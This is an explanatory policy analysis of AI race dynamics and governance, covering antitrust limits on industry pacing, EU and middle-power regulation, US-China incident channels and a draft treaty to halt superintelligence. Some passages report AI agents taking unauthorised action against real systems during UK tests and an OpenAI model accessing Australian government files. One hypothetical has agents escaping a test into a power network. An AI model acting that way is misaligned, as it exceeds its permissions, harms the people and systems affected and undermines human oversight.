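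OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the most demanding promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In the race model, a runner-up that joined the leader could remove most of the danger. But under its charter, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how likely the rival was to succeed. The charter doesn't specify whether assisting means lending staff, handing over compute or merely staying out of the way. No other company is a party to the promise, so a rival would struggle to enforce it.

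The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so OpenAI has not openly withdrawn its promise to step aside. But it would be unwise to rely on that promise, because the new principles OpenAI published in April did not mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) reported, and described the company as a much larger force in the world than before.

Keeping that commitment would also be much harder now than in 2018. According to AI Central, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, so OpenAI probably could not give its technology to Anthropic without first reaching an agreement with Microsoft. Competition authorities would also look closely at any deal in which one of the two leading developers agreed to stop competing.

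| Arrangement | Who takes part | Notable absences | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing warnings | Six members of the Forum | xAI, Chinese developers | Voluntary agreement |
| Testing each other | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google, Meta, xAI | Nothing beyond the first round |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic and its partners | OpenAI at the launch | Anthropic's terms of access |
| Renting compute | Pairs such as xAI and Anthropic | Not applicable | Commercial contracts |
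| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic; OpenAI has promised | Most others | Public promises |
| White House accord | Six companies | Microsoft, Amazon | Reputation |
| Stepping aside | OpenAI | Everyone else | OpenAI's own word |

A court would readily enforce the compute contracts, but they have little to do with safety. The promises that would change the race most are the easiest for the companies to drop.

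### What competition law allows

Even developers that trusted each other completely might not be allowed to agree on a slowdown. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. These include agreements to limit output, and Felstead argues that a joint pause could look like one.

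Courts may not accept safety as a justification even under the more lenient test. In 1978 a professional association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the law, which rests on the assumption that competition produces better results. A judge might see catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company that guessed wrong could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue it even if the federal government did not.

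Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the risk of cooperation depends on its design. Under the proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The table shows roughly how much risk different versions of this and other forms of cooperation carry.

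| What rivals do | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks | Low | A 2014 government statement accepts similar sharing |
| Pause independently | Low | There is no agreement |
| Sign separately with one auditor that can order pauses | Moderate | One company's failed test holds back another's product |
| Agree with each other to pause | High | It resembles a limit on output |
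| Obey a law that requires a pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The 2014 statement covers technical information about threats. As Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out, it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace of development or release dates. This gap is serious because a company can hardly check that a rival has slowed down without learning about its training plans. The features that make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

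Other legal protections are limited. The law that made research consortia such as SEMATECH legally safer covers pacing only in part, according to Holland & Knight. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when AI Central reviewed the matter. Informal encouragement from officials also offers little protection. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal employees had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. That ruling is probably relevant to the companies that agreed at the White House to meet regularly.

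Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies have certain conversations about safety. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver just to talk (both reported in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had meanwhile tried to put an exemption for AI into a defence bill.

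Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they are talking about different things. Existing law probably allows companies to discuss how to stop a jailbreak, but it is less clear that they can agree on how much compute to use next year. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, has invited developers to bring him their concerns, and according to Mondaq, the department can review a specific plan in advance. A company that wants to test the limits could start by approaching the department. European authorities could still disagree, since an American waiver does not bind them.

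Felstead thinks the cleanest answer is a law requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would partly do this. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. That would stop a particular dangerous model but would not set a pace for the whole industry. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill.

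### Investors, rank and China

Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air. Investors who pay that much expect rapid growth. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it still faces pressure to grow quickly.

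A joint slowdown costs investors less than a slowdown by one company, because customers can't switch to a faster rival. A chief executive can therefore defend it to shareholders more easily, but customers' inability to switch also makes competition lawyers suspicious.

Leading and trailing companies also have different interests. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. If everyone slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead and the followers lose their chance to catch up. A post from Anthropic's side, preserved in The Code/X Archive, says the company would prefer to slow only the most advanced models and leave those catching up alone. That is fairer to followers, but it shrinks the lead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a smaller lead means less safety. Slowing only the most advanced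 models works better in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a follower that merely catches up adds no danger, provided it then slows down too.

Chinese developers belong to none of these arrangements. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but open models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese companies would overtake them. This is one reason Amodei combines pacing with strict export controls, which he hopes will preserve the lead long enough for American companies to use it.

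### Are the leaders shutting out followers?

Critics of differing politics think the safety argument is a cover for protecting the leading developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Il Foglio describes the plan as a case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company voluntarily accepts a burden, then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, the Canadian developer, objects that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. His objection matters to middle powers because their governments would also be left out of those talks.

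Anthropic's main reply is that the rules it supports exempt small companies. Its draft framework applies only to developers of very large models that have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The post in The Code/X Archive adds that tougher tests for the best models put the leading developers at a disadvantage.

The exemption works well for start-ups but is less useful to a serious challenger, which would have to spend far more than $1 billion a year to get near the frontier. Any of the larger joint projects that middle powers have considered would exceed the limit if the law applied to it.

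Compliance is also likely to cost smaller developers a larger share of their revenue. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 40% of the revenue of a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold. A smaller developer would need a smaller team, but probably not a proportionally smaller one, because its largest model might need almost as many tests.

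The same article questions how independent the evaluators are. It says that METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and forbid tying their pay to the result, but companies could still pay them. Having a regulator choose and pay the evaluators would address more of this concern and make it harder for a leader to use inspections against its rivals.

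## Can safety arrangements work without the leading power?

Governments outside the United States have no say in what American developers promise each other or the White House, but they are exposed to the risks of what those developers build. They can publicly ask developers for more caution, test models together, set conditions for selling in their markets, or threaten to cut off trade. A public request costs almost nothing, but a trade threat could cost more than most governments have ever spent to prevent an accident.

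### A call from twenty countries

On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It asks companies for transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release and outside evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

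*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya and South Africa. Nobody signed for the United States, China, Britain or France. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later and noted that Japan and India were also missing. The list was still open, so a country may have joined overnight.

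As Hindustan Times pointed out, the call creates no agency and sets no thresholds, so a government gives up little by signing it, and signing changes little by itself. In Barrett's model, too, agreements attract many members only when there is little to gain from them. The call is also weaker than some earlier appeals. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures asked for international "red lines" on AI, with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* doubted that this would lead to much, largely because the United States was opposed. A year later, the twenty governments asked UN members only to "explore" an institution.

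The signatories may not agree on how much they need one. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, but less than three weeks later her technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's own AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Days after that, about 400 scientists asked for an international body to set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026)).

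Britain did not sign but wants to lead a similar effort. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

A declaration can help officials who later negotiate something binding, because they start with an agreed text, but on its own it gives a developer in California no new reason to delay a release.

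### Testing by permission

Governments have made more progress on testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science dates from 2024 and was until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

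Shared testing methods let one institute build on another's results instead of repeating them. They also make it harder for a developer to dismiss a bad result as the product of one country's odd test. But the guidance doesn't give any institute the right to access a model.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money than any other government body of its kind and routinely tests leading models before release, but only because developers let it. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra early but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

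The White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the September request to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The same office was reportedly behind the limits on GPT-5.6 in June (Hashim, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*).

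By 11 October Washington had reversed the request, reportedly after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Britain got its access back faster through diplomacy than it could have by negotiating a treaty. But Washington could make another request, and an institute that can lose its access within weeks has a reason to avoid annoying the people who grant it.

The institute can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, which makes Chinese models easier to examine in some ways than American ones. But the model is already public by then, and tests before release are more useful because the developer can still fix any problems the testers find.

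Developers have some reason to cooperate, because they get expert testing that they would otherwise have to pay for, and they would rather learn of a flaw before their customers do. In July 2026, for example, the British institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people on nineteen occasions across ten evaluation runs. But if a developer disagrees with a finding, or fixing the flaw would mean missing a launch date, the institute can't make it postpone the launch.

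On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed that their AI bodies would share good practice on security and testing, and exchange knowledge about what advanced systems can do. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that this creates no legal rights or obligations. The agreement is still useful to Norway, which is not in the ten-member network, because it provides a link to much more experienced testers. But the two governments cannot share findings about a model that neither has seen.

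### What the EU can require

The European Union can demand access by law. Its AI Act regulates *general-purpose* models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for other products. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the European AI Office.

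These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

This is an advantage over the British arrangement, but the rules have gaps. The law does not require an outside tester, so a developer can do its own testing. The most detailed instructions are in a voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign in 2025. The EU has not yet adopted a formal technical standard to replace the code.

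The larger gap is that the Act applies to models that developers put on the European market. If a developer keeps a model for its own research, or offers it only to American organisations as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the Commission has little basis to act, even though an accident with that model could still harm Europeans. Australia had this problem in September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, reportedly during testing. A law about sales applies to this stage of development only if the developer later wants to sell the same model in Europe.

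### How much other middle powers regulate

The EU would have more influence if other large markets had similar rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Japan, India, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, none of which has a frontier developer.

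Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills that dealt with general-purpose AI. They broke these into individual provisions and recorded who each one applied to and whether it was binding. They also recorded when a full search found nothing in one of their four subject areas. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

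| Subject | What they found | What is binding |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing large-scale risks | Provisions in 16 of the 20 | General duties on developers only in the EU and South Korea |
| Testing and verification | 136 provisions in 16 jurisdictions | Six provisions, of which two reach the developer |
| Prohibitions | 90 on uses, 24 on capabilities, 13 on outcomes | About half of those on uses and a fifth of those on capabilities |
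| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions | Duties on developers only in the EU |

Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on testing, 90 allowed an organisation to assess itself and 30 allowed for an independent tester. Eleven jurisdictions had an official evaluation body, but only the EU's could act on what it found. Only one prohibition covered help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covered the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

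Countries can sign declarations without having laws to match. South Africa's president signed the September call for mandatory testing, but the country had no provisions of any kind, according to the study, and its government had withdrawn a draft AI policy in April. Kenya, another signatory, had a demanding bill that its parliament had not passed.

The study, a working paper, contradicts itself on whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Its abstract says none does, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. The researchers also based their categories partly on the EU's law, which they acknowledge helps the EU look thorough. They left out defence and national security, and they examined what the texts require, not what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand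 ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's lack of binding law may matter less than the count suggests.

These countries are hard to call a regulatory bloc, because a developer that refused to be tested would break the law only in the EU and possibly South Korea. Elsewhere, it would only go against officials' wishes.

### Change the product or withhold it?

The EU hopes that its rules will spread through the market. After it tightened its data protection law in 2018, many companies applied much of it worldwide because running two data systems cost more than running one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect".

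Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether EU rules will change what AI developers do outside Europe. Christoph argues that they mostly won't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to Europeans. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

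Both arguments are about cost. Suppose a developer makes a profit of 20 a year in Europe, and Europe introduces a new rule. The developer can leave Europe and lose the 20, or stay and pay the basic cost of complying. If it stays, it must also either pay extra to keep a separate European version or apply the rule everywhere and lose some sales elsewhere.

| Type of rule | Basic cost | Extra cost of two versions | Sales lost if applied everywhere | Cheapest choice |
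|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra documents | 2 | 1 | 3 | Comply in Europe only (3) |
| A change to training | 5 | 10 | 2 | Comply everywhere (7) |
| A very demanding rule | 15 | 10 | 8 | Leave Europe (20) |

The numbers are invented, but real companies have made similar choices. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT there. It came back about four weeks later with an age check and clearer privacy notices. That same week, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. Italy is a small market, so OpenAI was probably also thinking about the rest of Europe. By contrast, when Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in 2024, the licence for those that could process images excluded people and companies based in the EU.

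The example also suggests which safety rules will spread. A filter that stops a model from helping with a biological weapon loses the developer hardly any legitimate sales, so the developer has little reason to remove it outside Europe. But if a rule delayed each release by three months for testing, applying it everywhere would give rivals three months to win customers, so the developer would probably release in America first and in Europe later. Europe can therefore do more to improve safeguards than to slow development.

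A developer's threat to withdraw from Europe is also more believable if Europeans need the product more than the developer needs Europe. A company that is short of chips can sell the same computing time to customers elsewhere. If Washington already bars exports of a model to Europe, the company loses no sales by staying out.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Some researchers think middle powers should go much further. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies. It uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for the usual response, which is to ally with a superpower and hope it respects the ally's sovereignty afterwards. A 2025 follow-up describes how middle powers could prevent the development of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people)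 without waiting for the United States or China to agree.

The plan is a binding treaty that works in stages:

1. States sign, but the treaty takes effect only when its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, no member has to confront a superpower.
2. Members accept limits and inspections on their own AI research. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them.
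3. The treaty lists forbidden kinds of research and a penalty for each. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation, and all members impose them together.
4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
5. As membership grows, staying out costs more. Eventually one superpower joins because this would badly weaken the other, which then has to follow.

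The middle-power plan would borrow from a draft treaty for its inspections: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft treaty starts with Washington and Beijing, whereas the middle-power plan is intended to bring them in last.

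The population threshold is harder to reach than it looks. By rough 2025 figures, the twenty countries that signed the September call have about 15% of the world's output but only 6% of its people. Adding the rest of the EU would bring them to about 25% and 9%. India alone would then take them past both thresholds. Without India, they would need several very large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. India did not sign even the September call, though signing would have required nothing of it.

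### Could the members afford it?

Members would be harmed even before any superpower retaliated. Restricting AI services from outsiders would limit their own access, as Washington did for eighteen days in June 2026, but on a larger scale and with no end date. They would also give up sales of chipmaking machines, memory and other parts of the supply chain to their best customers.

Trade penalties would then hurt some members much more than others. Canada's exports of goods to the United States are worth about a fifth of its economy, while Germany's are worth about 4%. The plan spreads retaliation across the members by having them act together, but Washington could still raise tariffs on Canada and not on Germany. The other members would have to compensate Canada to keep the group together, and the published outline includes no fund for that.

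Supporters reply that these costs are small next to human extinction. Suppose a government counts a catastrophe as a loss of fifty years of national income, and the treaty as a whole lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. The treaty is then worth half a year's income to that country, enough to justify enduring ten years of retaliation that costs 5% of income a year.

But each government can ask what its own membership adds. If one country's departure would raise the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, its membership is worth 5% of a year's income. A country losing 5% of its income a year to retaliation should then leave after one year, and a country losing 20% should leave after three months. This is the free-rider problem again, and side deals could make it worse. One defender of the plan suggests very heavy penalties for leaving, but admits that governments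 would ultimately need to be deeply convinced of the danger.

The right of self-defence is the weakest part. The UN Charter allows force "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disagreed about how imminent an attack must be before a state can strike first. Few would count a training run as an imminent attack. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, while most of the likely members have none, so a threat to attack an American data centre would be hard to believe. If Washington did believe the threat, it would have more reason to rush to finish before the penalties took effect.

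By its own account, the plan depends on timing, and even complete isolation may fail once a superpower thinks it is close to winning. The plan is therefore most likely to work while the danger seems remote, which is also when governments are least willing to make the sacrifices it requires.

Parts of the plan would be useful without the rest. Governments could agree in advance how they would respond to specific dangerous acts, for instance by suspending purchases from a developer whose agents had attacked a public system. A suspension would cost far less than an embargo, and a developer would know about the penalty before taking the risk.

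### Is leverage better spent on access?

Leicht, who wrote the $500 billion plan for a frontier model, thinks it is counterproductive for middle powers to try to constrain American developers through regulation. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, which is politically hard to enforce against frontier developers. Earlier European technology laws spread partly because few people in Washington paid attention, which is no longer true. He recommends that middle powers govern how people use AI instead.

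Part of his concern is that if a middle power uses what little leverage it has to demand safety tests, it may have less to offer when it needs guaranteed access to the models. It may also irritate a government that can cut off that access.

The British case gives him some support. Britain has no law that compels developers to submit to testing, and kept good enough relations with Washington to recover its early access within weeks. Forethought also advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI. It recommends that they build up things powerful AI will need, such as factories, robots and semiconductors, and keep any nuclear deterrent they have.

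But a country that bargains only for access may get a good model and still be exposed to accidents with the next one. Australians could use OpenAI's models in September, and one of those models still got into a government website.

Some safety demands also use up much more leverage than others. Asking a developer to slow down threatens its business and the American lead, and Leicht is probably right that middle powers can't force a slowdown through regulation. Asking for an incident report is much easier. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and in October President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. A developer that has to write the report anyway loses little by sending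 a copy to the Australian or Canadian government.

Ten of the twenty jurisdictions in the study have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents, even in voluntary guidance. They could create one without a treaty, a frontier model or US permission. A reporting duty wouldn't prevent the first accident, but it would help other governments prepare for later ones, provided the developer's own government let the developer share the details.

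## What can the two leading powers agree on?

Within days of the twenty-country call to share reports of serious AI incidents, the United States agreed to set up a channel for sharing them with China instead. The two powers have since agreed on a little more, but so far only to talk about the dangers of AI and to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither step would slow AI development.

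### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The talks go back to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced a formal dialogue on AI, as South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Before President Xi Jinping's return visit in September, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

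Xi's visit produced two agreements on AI. The United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American account, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the relevant part. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry described both agreements in almost the same words but called the technology AI. The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

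Accounts of their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, match less closely. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this one of the trip's major achievements. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Xi as saying only that the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xi had said much the same in Washington in September.

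It is hard to hold either side to an unwritten understanding that only one of them has described. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "major" and "involved" are vague. An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten seconds would count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that China's armed forces want AI partly because it speeds up their decisions.

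Trump's position has moved quickly. In September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. On 20 November, with technology outages growing in the United States, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

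### An alert about what, and to whom?

Stan notes that the White House has not defined what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash, and who will staff each end of the line. Neither government has published what the other must do after receiving an alert.

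Suppose AI agents escape from an American developer's test and enter a Chinese power company's network. The developer might notice first, but the agreement is between governments, so someone has to decide when the developer must tell Washington and when Washington must tell Beijing. Bessent's Treasury led the talks, but it doesn't run cyber defence. Chinese engineers would want the agents' records to find out what the agents had touched, but the developer would worry that the records would reveal how its best model works.

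The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific when they set up their hotline in June 1963. Their memorandum named the cable and radio routes and the equipment, and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages had taken about twelve hours to arrive and decode. In 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. The hotline did not limit either side's weapons, and both kept building them.

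A hotline also fails if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

### Why a warning is easier to agree on than a limit

If one country's AI agents accidentally attack the other, neither government wants to start a war over it, so both gain from a warning, whichever of them is ahead. A government can also report an accident without delaying any model or letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. A limit on training, by contrast, holds both sides back for as long as it lasts, and each has to trust that the other isn't secretly exceeding it.

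A warning has to be believable. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that the break-in at the power company was deliberate. A message from Washington calling it an accident shouldn't change that estimate, because a guilty government would send the same message. But suppose Washington also shuts the agents down within an hour and hands over their records. If an innocent government would always do this and a guilty one would do it only a fifth of the time, Beijing should lower its estimate to about 8%. So the channel will work much better if the two sides agree in advance on what information and help must come with an alert.

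Bessent had also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would also reveal fairly little, because a government can explain how it tests a model without showing the model. The benefit depends on whether each country's developers then use the tests.

### New chip limits on the day of the summit

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in other countries' data centres. Chinese companies that could not import these chips had been able to rent them abroad and use them over the internet. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The rule followed a spying scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive to resign.

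Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's less advanced H200 with a licence, but Bessent says they have ordered few because they are trying to build their own chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could resume its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Its suspension of the ban was due to expire in late November, and the wider trade truce ends on 10 January.

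The summit went ahead anyway. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The two aims are compatible up to a point. The chip rule affects which country gets ahead, while the channel deals with accidents that would hurt both, so each side can want a warning without liking or trusting the other.

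One side might start to treat talks as a favour it can withdraw. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. If it suspended talks on AI in response to chip limits, the two countries might lose them just when tensions made them most useful.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, shows how much more a serious limit would require. The United States and China would be the first members of a council in charge of the agreement, and would try to bring in every other country. The draft includes these rules:

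- Nobody may start a new training run above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Members find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and check how their owners use them.
- Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.
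- Members restrict chip exports to countries that stay out. Against anyone who persists, they can move from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the work directly.

The upper limit on training compute is low, at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training Switzerland's modest Apertus model took about six times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and members would encourage narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The ban might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of controlling advanced AI.

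The draft restricts research as well as chips because, without the research ban, members would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. But the draft cites a trend in which the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. If that trend continued for four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ calculations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²², and the same sixteen chips could train it in about three weeks.

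The paper acknowledges that the agreement would end the United States' lead, could expose sensitive information and would give governments powers they might abuse. It argues that these drawbacks are worth accepting because continuing the race could lead to human extinction. A government that thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand, rather than one in ten, might not accept these drawbacks.

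### What inspectors could check today

| What to check | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records | Smaller or disguised sites |
| New chips | Counts at the few factories that make them | Smuggling after the sale |
| What known chips are doing | Inspectors with regular physical access | Remote checks are at an early stage |
| Chips already sold | Intelligence work, mandatory reports, surprise inspections | Nobody has a complete list |
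| Banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence work | An idea needs no large building |

Even a small share of existing chips could be enough for a forbidden run if inspectors missed it. Stanford estimates that the world's AI compute is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s. If inspectors missed 1% of that and one developer gathered it in a single place, the developer could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ calculations in about four hours, or one a hundred times larger in about 17 days. The draft therefore requires members to search for chips instead of relying on owners to declare them, since each power would assume that the other was hiding some.

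The 2025 paper presents its plan as technically sufficient for a world in which nobody has yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model. If someone had, or if AI could already do much of the work of AI research, the paper says members would also have to control how people run existing models, which would be more invasive. By September 2026 Amodei was arguing that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, so a version written now would probably need some of those extra controls.

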